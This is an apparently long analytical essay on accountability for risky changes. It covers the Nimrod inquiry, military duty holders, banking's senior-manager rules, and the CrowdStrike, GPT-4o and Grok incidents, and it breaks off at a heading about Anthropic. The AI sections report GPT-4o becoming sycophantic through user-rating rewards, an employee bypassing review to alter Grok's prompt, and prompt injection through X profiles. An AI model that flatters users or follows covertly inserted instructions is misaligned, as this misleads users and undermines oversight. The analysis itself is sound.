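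Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. Manufacturers had created the hazard by fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it to a cooling system in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so Haddon-Cave had to infer the source of the fuel, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

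The ministry had a chance to find this hazard before the accident. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations took part:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", among them the risk of fire from the duct. At the handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished.
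- The ministry's Nimrod project team gave the task to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed off the work. It later classed the duct fire as a tolerable risk.
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It also signed off the work, although its staff had not read any of BAE's reports.

The review took place and an independent party signed it, but each organisation behaved as if another had done the thinking. Haddon-Cave also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe that will treat a safety case as a form to complete and a hazard marked "open" as unfinished paperwork.

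### A name on paper

Haddon-Cave said that complexity in the ministry had diluted responsibility until it was difficult to work out who was accountable for what. Safety committees and working parties had multiplied. Still, the ministry delegated responsibility for airworthiness to named individuals through a chain of letters, and the leader of the Nimrod project team was in that chain.

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes the team leader's position. His team belonged to the ministry's logistics organisation, which had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. The team also had to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan and keep the Nimrods flying past their planned retirement, because their replacement was late. Meanwhile the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a tier of senior officers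 above him from the chain of delegation. He told the inquiry that he felt "abandoned" when that tier was removed.

So he was formally accountable for safety, but he also had to deliver the savings, and the people who might have checked his work had gone. He was in a similar position to Mulloy, who both set and lifted the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. A new system that only made one person's accountability more prominent would have left this problem in place.

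### Three levels of duty holder

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. It created an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, on 1 April 2010, and set up a chain of "duty holders" for military flying. A duty holder is the accountable owner of the risk to life from a set of aircraft. The regulator's *RA 1020* describes the three levels of duty holder, and its *RA 1210*, in a version replaced in November 2024, set out which risks each level could accept.

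| Level | Who holds the post | Risks they could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Senior duty holder | The head of the Navy, Army or RAF | Very high |
| Operating duty holder | A two-star officer, such as an air vice-marshal, with experience of operating aircraft | High and medium |
| Delivery duty holder | Usually the commander of an air station | Low |

The grade of a risk depends on the worst credible outcome and how often it is likely to happen. An accident that could kill three or more service personnel is "catastrophic". A catastrophic risk is graded at least medium even if nobody expects such an accident in ten years, so a station commander cannot accept it. Under this system, an air vice-marshal or someone more senior would have had to decide whether to accept the risk of a fire that could destroy a Nimrod.

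The head of each service appoints the other duty holders by name, and they formally accept the role. The regulator checks their experience and training first. Each has a personal legal duty of care towards the people under their command, anyone temporarily involved in the flying, and members of the public it could harm. A new duty holder should review every existing risk to life and decide whether they are personally content with it, rather than rely on a predecessor's approval.

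The duty-holder chain runs alongside the ordinary chain of command. Commanders direct what the forces deliver, but they may not direct or try to influence a duty holder's safety decisions. The Nimrod team leader had no such protection from pressure to meet his savings target.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

A duty holder has to show separately that each risk to life is "as low as reasonably practicable" and that it is "tolerable". For the first test, the duty holder looks at every further measure that could reduce the risk, and may reject one only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

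Suppose a £4 million extinguisher system would cut the expected number of deaths over a fleet's remaining life from 0.5 to 0.1. If planners value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £0.8 million, a fifth of the cost, and the system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The duty holder might still have to buy it, because a cost of five times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate when the risk is high. The regulation sets no fixed multiple, and it does not allow a duty holder to rely on this sort of calculation alone.

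The second test asks whether the remaining risk is worth taking for the benefit. A rescue flight might justify a risk that a training flight would not. Passing one test does not mean passing the other, since a risk can be impossible to reduce further and still be too high for the job.

Reasonable people disagree about how to apply these tests. The coroner at the XV230 inquest recommended grounding the Nimrods until certain repairs were done, but Haddon-Cave said this misunderstood "as low as reasonably practicable". The Military Aviation Authority warned duty holders that only a court can definitively settle whether their argument was valid, and only after an accident.

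### Stopping the flying, or passing the risk up

A duty holder who cannot show that a risk passes both tests is expected to stop routine flying. If they lack the money or authority to reduce the risk, they refer it to the duty holder above, who decides what to do and reports back. A risk that could cause a public outcry goes to the Secretary of State before the head of a service accepts it. The head of the defence safety regulator hears about the most serious referrals at the same time, so a single service cannot easily keep them to itself.

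Special rules apply when a duty holder thinks a proposed budget cut would make flying unsafe. The duty holder records an objection, which stays in the planning papers until it is resolved. Only a named officer or official of at least two-star rank can overrule it, and that person owns the decision. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the duty holder does not have to accept the risk even then, so someone who cuts a maintenance budget cannot make the station commander accountable for the result.

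In war, an operational commander can order a flight outside the limits a duty holder has set, but the commander then owns the risk and has to justify the decision, afterwards if necessary. The regulator considers 72 hours the longest reasonable departure from the limits, except in the most unusual circumstances. If the commander and the duty holder disagree, the dispute can go as far as the Chief of the Defence Staff. This is close to NASA's real-time waiver, but it also clearly moves ownership of the risk to the person who gives the order.

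The arrangement's weak point is its check on the duty holder. The Military Aviation Authority's *NAA 20/11* warned that a lack of independent review could lead to poor safety decisions, and gave much of the reviewing role to a "senior operator", an experienced flyer who advises each duty holder. But according to the Authority's *Regulatory Article 1022*, the operating duty holder selects this adviser, who may therefore find it hard to object. The regulator's own auditors provide a second check.

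Matching accountability with control also took time. In 2015 the Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* shifted the emphasis of duty holders' accountability towards safe operation, on the grounds that they had no authority over airworthiness and maintenance standards. The later *RA 1020* again makes duty holders accountable for maintenance, but only for overseeing it where an accredited organisation does the work.

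### How well it has worked

The MAA External Audit Panel reviewed the new regulator's progress in about 2012. Its report, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, found that the duty holders were in post and understood the idea of risk to life. But the regulator had never been fully staffed, and its first surge of regulations had created a "bow wave" of work for the duty holders. The panel mainly checked whether the ministry had done what it promised, and did not compare decisions before and after the change.

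Later reports cover the whole of defence, where duty holding also applies to some dangerous activities on land and at sea. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026) attributes most failures to people not following existing policy. It lists unclear ownership, inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision as recurring problems, with the clearest examples on land. Service inquiries have repeatedly found similar faults. The regulator also observed a tendency to treat governance activity and expressions of confidence as proof that somebody was controlling the risk, much as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

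Air Command received a higher safety rating than the Army or the Navy. Duty holding may have worked better in aviation, where it is most developed, but aviation also has stricter licensing, better records and a longer tradition of reporting faults. Death counts are even weaker evidence of whether duty holding works. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* recorded three safety-related deaths, down from nine the year before. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, twelve deaths would still split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. Duty holders were in place in both years, so a real fall would need another explanation.

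The ministry is now changing the system. In its September 2026 operating model, the Ministry of Defence (2026) says it "can" apply duty holding to high-risk activities, and it reserves the title of executive duty holder for people it has formally appointed to specific activities. The Defence Safety Authority had warned in its report that such changes needed clear evidence, because the existing arrangements had come out of past accidents and inquiries. Limiting duty holders to the most dangerous work could make their role clearer, but it could also lead to arguments about which activities qualify, like those among American nuclear operators over which changes are "minimal".

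### Senior managers in banks

Banking has a comparable system with a somewhat different record. After the 2008 financial crisis, *Changing Banking for Good* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013) found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016 in response.

Each senior manager needs approval from the regulators and has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The bank keeps a map of all these responsibilities, which makes it easier to find an area that nobody owns. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager in charge of that area, but only if they can prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped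 the idea.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, relied heavily on surveys and interviews for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, published in December 2020. About 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and may have been describing better paperwork. The regime reached banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, so a researcher could run a much better test by comparing misconduct in firms that had joined with misconduct in firms that had not yet joined.

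Regulators have punished few senior managers. The case closest to a risky technical change concerns TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The move left many customers struggling to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised its main supplier, including the supplier's readiness for the move. The bank itself had already paid £48.65 million. Like QinetiQ's staff, he had accepted other people's assurances, but this time the regulator could identify who was responsible for testing them.

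A small number of fines could mean either that the regime deters misconduct or that cases are hard to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed lightening the regime by requiring advance approval for fewer posts and giving firms more time to arrange cover when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. The proposals kept the central idea of named managers with written responsibilities.

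### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tested accountability more directly, by telling some people and not others that they will have to justify a judgement. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability does not reliably improve thinking. It helps most when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will answer to an audience that:

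1. has views they do not know;
2. cares about accuracy;
3. is interested in how they decided, rather than only in the result;
4. is reasonably well informed;
5. has a legitimate reason to ask.

In one of the studies behind this conclusion, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked people for their views on controversial political topics. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they knew shifted towards those views. When they didn't know the listener's views, people thought in a more complex and self-critical way. But those who had committed to a position before listing their thoughts mostly defended it.

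All three reactions are easy to imagine in a duty holder. An officer who knows that the commander wants the aircraft in the air is answering to an audience whose views are known, which is a good reason to keep the two chains separate. A duty holder who has already accepted a risk will tend to defend that decision, so the fresh review by each new duty holder is probably worthwhile. The regulator can be a well-informed audience only if it has enough qualified staff.

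Other experiments have compared judging people on how they make a decision with judging them on its outcome. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had people make business investments and then gave them bad news about their choice. People who expected to be judged on how they had made the decision put less new money into the failing product than people who expected to be judged on results. This seems to be because people judged on results need their first choice to succeed. Shuttle managers who had approved flights with damaged seals faced similar pressure to be proved right.

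Earlier research had favoured process accountability, but De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that its advantage held for fairly simple judgements and disappeared for more complex ones. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those who answered for accuracy beat those who answered for process by a gap that grew over time. Process accountability was better at getting people to share useful knowledge.

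The forecasters made many predictions and soon found out which were right. Someone who accepts the risk of a rare fire may go a whole career without useful feedback. A duty holder whose aircraft all come home has a perfect record on outcomes, but so did everyone who worked on the Nimrod's safety case until September 2006. For rare disasters it therefore makes more sense to judge an owner mainly on the evidence they looked at and the questions they asked. The bank regulators' test of "reasonable steps" is of this type, although an investigation usually starts only once something has gone wrong. (None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk, and most of the early ones lasted less than an afternoon, so they are a guide to how owners might behave rather than a measurement.)

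### The owner as scapegoat

Naming one person may simply give an organisation somebody to blame, while the people who cut the budget, designed the part and set the deadline carry on as before. When the government announced the duty-holder system, Blackburn complained in The Spectator that ministers did not seem to be directly accountable for any further disaster, even though they set the budgets.

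The Nimrod review attracted this criticism. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two senior officers who had run the logistics organisation. A campaigner's website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that he blamed the wrong people and left out earlier cuts, including one in 1992, that would have weakened his case. That is one partisan's claim, but the general worry is reasonable, because an investigator has to choose a start date, and anyone who held the post before then escapes blame.

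Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation as well as the ten people he named. He thought these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. Two of the ten were at the top of the organisation that imposed the savings, whereas scapegoats are usually more junior.

The better protection is to give owners authority before anything goes wrong. A duty holder can stop routine flying and refuse a risk, and anyone who overrules a budget objection must do so by name. An owner with none of these powers is likely to become a scapegoat. It is harder to know how often duty holders use them. A published count of refusals, stopped flights and overruled objections would be more persuasive evidence of their authority than the regulation, though a low count would not prove that all was well.

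### Defensive owners and hidden problems

Owners who fear punishment may also protect themselves in ways that harm others. They can refuse reasonable risks, commission unnecessary reports, or avoid learning about a problem that they would then have to own. Medicine offers some evidence of this. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey took place during a malpractice insurance crisis and doctors had an interest in showing that lawsuits did harm. Still, officers and bankers probably act defensively too.

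The duty-holder system may encourage defensive paperwork, since an owner has a reason to collect a very thick file if a court will judge the argument after an accident. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and wanted safety cases to be short, produced in-house and easy to understand. He also warned against being "risk averse", since the armed forces cannot avoid danger altogether.

Hiding problems is the more serious danger, because a reviewer cannot assess a fault that nobody reports. One of the first penalties under the Senior Managers Regime involved something close to this. In 2018 the regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a recruit to the bank. He did this even though he was a named senior manager with clear responsibilities.

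The usual answer is what Haddon-Cave, following the psychologist James Reason, calls a "just culture", in which people do not suffer for reporting honest mistakes but still answer for recklessness or concealment. This fits fairly well with judging owners on process. An owner who learns of a fault, records it and sends it to the next level has done the job, even if the aircraft is grounded for a week and the commander is furious. Avoiding the question is a failure even if no fire ever results.

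## Software and chatbot updates: CrowdStrike, GPT-4o and Grok

A military duty holder can take days or weeks to decide whether to accept a risk. Many software teams release several changes a day, and one change can reach millions of machines within an hour. In 2024 and 2025, CrowdStrike, OpenAI and xAI each released a change that went badly wrong, although each company already had some form of review. Surveys of software teams also cast doubt on whether extra approval makes ordinary changes safer.

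### A configuration file at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed, and airlines, banks and healthcare providers were still having trouble days later. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

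Falcon received updates by two routes, which CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes.

| | Program updates | Rapid updates |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | The program itself | Rules describing suspicious behaviour to look for |
| Checks | Automated and manual tests, including stress tests | An automatic check by a tool called the Content Validator |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own staff, then early adopters, then everyone | Everyone at once |
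| Customer's choice | The latest version, or one or two versions older | No choice of version |

CrowdStrike sent out the file that caused the crashes by the rapid route. The file contained two new rules for spotting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to pass messages to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a rule of this type could set conditions on 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for more than four months because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the 21st place, which accepts any value, so Falcon never looked for the missing one. One of the July rules set a real condition there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list in the computer's memory and crashed Windows.

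The Content Validator did check the new rules, but it checked them against a definition that listed 21 inputs, so it found nothing wrong.

The underlying mistake was in the program, which had been through the full set of tests and the staged release in February. Those tests could not have found it, because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st place. CrowdStrike also puts each Windows version of Falcon through a Microsoft certification programme, which tests it with the rule files current at the time. So every review covered the program with the old rules, and CrowdStrike kept changing the rules afterwards.

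CrowdStrike said it released the July rules without more testing because of a stress test in March, trust in the Content Validator, and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. None of those four had used the 21st input. Shuttle managers had relied on earlier safe returns in much the same way.

The company's root cause analysis states that a rule file "is configuration data; it is not code". That is accurate, but the distinction also determined how much review the file got, much as "replacement in kind" does for a change at a chemical plant. A faster route is reasonable in general, because attackers change their methods quickly and a slow release leaves customers exposed. That argument is less convincing for this update, which was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm.

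The preliminary review does not identify anyone who approved the release. Rules routinely went out once they passed an automatic check, so perhaps no one thought of this release as a decision.

CrowdStrike then made or promised these changes:

- The tool that builds Falcon now confirms that the number of inputs matches the definition.
- Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it.
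- Every new rule goes through testing, where previously only a sample rule of each type had to pass a stress test.
- New rules go to a small "canary" group of machines, then to larger groups in turn, with a waiting period at each step. CrowdStrike withdraws a rule that causes problems.
- Customers can choose when and where to install rule updates.
- Two outside companies are reviewing the code, and there is an independent review of the whole process from development to release.

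Most of these are engineering controls. The length check would have prevented the crash whether or not anyone had signed off on the update. The canary group would have worked too, even with only ten office machines, because the file was liable to crash any Windows machine running a recent version of Falcon.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

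The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

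OpenAI trains a model like this partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more high-scoring ones. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Airlines face the same problem when deferred repairs that are harmless individually become dangerous in combination.

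OpenAI reviewed the model fairly extensively before launch. It ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. In-house experts talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Then, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. A failed safety test could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block a launch.

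The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. Some of the experts said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time and its Model Spec, the written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

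In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to please people tends to get good ratings, so the fault would have improved the test result. The experts' opinions were the only evidence independent of any measurement the company had already chosen, but they were also the vaguest.

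OpenAI launched an update that had good results even though a few experienced testers felt uneasy about it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". The testers needed to show that the update was bad, while everyone else could cite favorable numbers. NASA's engineers had a similar difficulty when they asked for pictures of Columbia's wing. The cases are only partly comparable, since "slightly off" is a much less specific warning than a hole in a wing, and a company that delayed every update for a remark like that might release almost nothing.

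OpenAI uses "we" throughout its account, lists the company as the author, and does not identify who made the decision or who could have decided differently. It commendably accepts that interpreting user feedback correctly was the company's responsibility, but a company cannot be an accountable owner in the sense that a duty holder is.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed remedies that included better training techniques, changes to system prompts and more guardrails for honesty. The longer account of 2 May added changes to the approval process. OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was informal and the A/B test looked good. It planned to test for sycophancy before release and, in some cases, to run an optional trial phase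 for volunteers. It had not announced this update because it expected people would hardly notice it, but it concluded that "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

The promise to block launches is the most important of these because it gives a reviewer's objection some force. It would be stronger if OpenAI had said whose objection counts. If two out of ten testers dislike the next update and the A/B results are excellent, someone may stop the launch under the new policy, but the same people who launched in April could launch again on the same evidence.

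### A change to Grok's prompt

Sunday night's repair at OpenAI shows how useful a system prompt can be, since staff could change a model's behaviour overnight without retraining it. A prompt needs protection for the same reason, because someone who can edit a few lines of text can change what the model tells everybody.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin as saying that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the episode showed that "the system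 is working as it should", because anyone could read the prompt. But this let people detect the change only after it had reached the public. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which suggests that a review took place and failed.

A more serious case followed three months later. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific answer on a political topic. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including one about why business software is hard to replace. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said it had circumvented the existing code review for prompts.

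The statement implies that an employee made the change, but it does not name them or explain how they got round the review. It also does not identify who was responsible for the prompt, who may not be the person who edited it. Grok generated a reply to a user that blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what its company's staff did. In February, Babuschkin had described the employee involved then as someone from OpenAI who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Very few companies can rely on all new employees absorbing the culture before they get access to the product.

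If one person can skip a review at 3 am, the review is an administrative control with no other control behind it. Software can enforce the review by blocking a prompt from going live until a second person approves it. People will still need a way to bypass the block in an emergency, but the system can record each bypass and alert the owner.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on changes. It would add checks to make sure that employees could not change the prompt without review. And it would have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock.

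### The test in July

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code elsewhere in the system brought old instructions back into use. They told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering, which it did even when the post was extremist. Staff found the lines responsible by testing different versions of the instructions.

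According to xAI, nobody bypassed the review of prompts this time, but a code change altered the instructions indirectly. The July incident is therefore an imperfect test of the promise that employees would not change the prompt without review. It does show that the promise was too narrow, because changes other than prompt edits can affect the instructions a model receives. CrowdStrike had the opposite problem, with strict review for code and little for the data that the code read.

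The July incident tested the monitoring team much more directly. The faulty update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for roughly three hours or more after staff knew. Staff could have switched the replies off, as they eventually did, without knowing the cause, though they may have needed the time to investigate.

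xAI had also made a deliberate change to the prompt at around the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on 8 July that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. This was not one of the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies. It is a reminder that a review which only confirms that the company wanted a change will not protect users from changes the company does want.

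In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a Senate task force asked xAI which checks it had put in place after saying in May that nobody would be able to modify the prompts without review, and whether it had followed a different process for the May update. These were the right questions, because xAI's May statement had promised checks without describing them.

The company seems to have kept its promise to publish its prompts. In mid-July it found that its newest model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI when a user asked for its opinion. Willison (2025) linked to the revised prompt on GitHub, which told the model to rely on independent analysis. Outsiders could see that fix, but publication does not let them stop a change before it takes effect.

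In August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk in their X profiles and got Grok to repeat them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch'*. This is prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions or other text in material that a model reads. It is a real weakness, but it has little bearing on the remedy because no employee had to change anything for it to happen.

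### Does approval make software safer?

The natural reaction to failures like these is to require more approvals. Many companies already have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists who approve important changes before release. The best-known evidence against such boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software.

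DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people about their teams. It sorted the teams into elite, high, medium and low performers using four measures: how often a team released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure. About 12% were low performers, for whom 46–60% of changes typically caused a failure, compared with 0–15% in the other groups. The researchers also asked how each organisation approved changes, and looked for links between the answers and performance.

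Respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures, which they said agreed with their 2014 research. (One sentence in their report describes the earlier link as a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which would mean that approval helped, but the rest of the passage makes clear that this is a slip.) Teams that clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, whatever the process was like.

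DORA also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. If each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a release with one change fails 2% of the time, and a release with fifty fails about 64% of the time. Part of that increase comes from counting by release, since fifty changes would cause one failure on average whether they were released together or separately. But when a batch of fifty fails, somebody has to work out which change was responsible. OpenAI's April update was a small batch, and the company could only give an "early assessment" of which parts had caused the trouble.

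These findings don't show that approval boards cause failures. The 2.6 figure partly reflects how the study defines a low performer. Slow, infrequent releases are half of that definition, and waiting for a board makes releases slower and less frequent. Failures may also lead to boards, since the DORA researchers observe that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Boards would then be common at companies with unreliable software even if every board did some good. Company size is another possible explanation, because large companies performed worse in the survey and probably have more boards.

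The figure also sounds more dramatic than it is. If half of all teams had formal approval and 12% overall were low performers, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 17% of teams with formal approval were low performers, compared with 7% of those without it. Most teams with formal approval would still be doing reasonably well. The answers were respondents' own estimates, and the report's 3% margin of error covers sampling error but not bias in who chose to respond. A better test would pick teams at random to drop their approval boards, then count failures from system records.

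There is little newer evidence on this point. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still rests on the 2019 results. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* also associated effective change management with automation and less manual approval, but it is also a survey with the same limitations, and Puppet has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells automation software.

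Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) studied technology changes at financial firms, using figures for 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, only 1.6% of changes caused an incident, but that came to more than 13,767 incidents. The rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes, which usually get less review. The FCA thought people might take more care in an emergency.

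Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that approval boards at these firms passed more than 90% of the major changes in the FCA's sample, and that some had never rejected one. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that boards might be acting more as "flight control", keeping changes out of each other's way, than as a check on quality. That may be right, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it. When about 96% of major changes cause no incident, even a board with perfect foresight would approve nearly everything. People may also fix or withdraw bad proposals because they know a board will review them, so judging a board would require knowing what it had changed or deterred.

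However, the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place longer had higher success rates, Regulation Tomorrow reports. This too is only a correlation, and firms with older arrangements may simply be more experienced. Together with DORA's results, it suggests that a process people know and understand works better than a new layer of approval added after an accident.

### Peer review, staged release and rollback

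DORA agrees that no one person should control a change from beginning to end. It prefers peer review, in which another team member reads each change before it joins the main version of the program. The development software records who approved each change and can block any that lacks a second approval. Automatic tests run on every change, and a company can set limits, for instance on computing costs, that even two people together may not exceed.

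Peer reviewers understand the code much better than a distant board does, and they can respond within hours. But they usually share the author's deadline and assumptions. In the first Grok incident, reviewers apparently missed a one-line instruction that members of the public noticed at once, which counts against peer review. For most changes this weakness matters little, because other protections catch what the reviewer misses.

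One of these protections is staged release, which limits how many people a bad change can reach. It works less well when the fault is rare. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of producing at least one crash, while a trial on 50,000 has a chance of more than 99%. The team also has to wait long enough at each stage for the fault to appear.

A team can combine this with automatic rollback, in which software monitors measurements such as crashes or errors and restores the previous version if they pass a limit someone set in advance. Rollback is close to ideal for crashes, and it works even if nobody is awake or willing to admit a mistake.

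Staged release with automatic rollback might have been useless for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's A/B test was already a small staged release, and the update passed. An automatic rollback based on user ratings would have left the sycophantic version in place and might even have withdrawn a more honest one. Staged release and rollback depend on a measurement that gets worse when the product does. The case for letting an uneasy reviewer stop the launch is stronger when no such measurement exists, as with a chatbot's tone.

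A rollback also has to undo the harm. Most software failures are reversible. When a shop's website goes down, for example, the team restores it and customers come back. DORA's best teams typically restored service in less than an hour. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's update did not restart the machines that had already crashed, and restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Harm is hardest to reverse at places like chemical works, where the first failure may kill people and there is no previous version to restore.

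Ordinary software also fails often enough for people to learn from it. A system with a catastrophic hazard can easily get through a trial period without an accident. The Flixborough bypass ran for two months before it failed, and the shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last launch. DORA's finding that approval boards don't reduce failures is about common, mostly recoverable faults, so it is weak evidence about whether an independent reviewer would reduce rare and permanent ones.

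DORA's guidance warns against treating all changes equally, and recommends that teams identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. Senior people still weigh in on decisions that trade speed against risk. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on teams classifying changes correctly. Until 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike would presumably have classified its rule files as low-risk.

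## Anthropic's missing filters and reduced safeguards, 2025–2026

CrowdStrike's faulty file and the July update to Grok were each live for less than a day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went about eleven months without running one of its most important safeguards on contractors' conversations. It also removed other safeguards so that testers could find out what its models were capable of. In the spring of 2026, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could handle them.

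### Eleven months without filters

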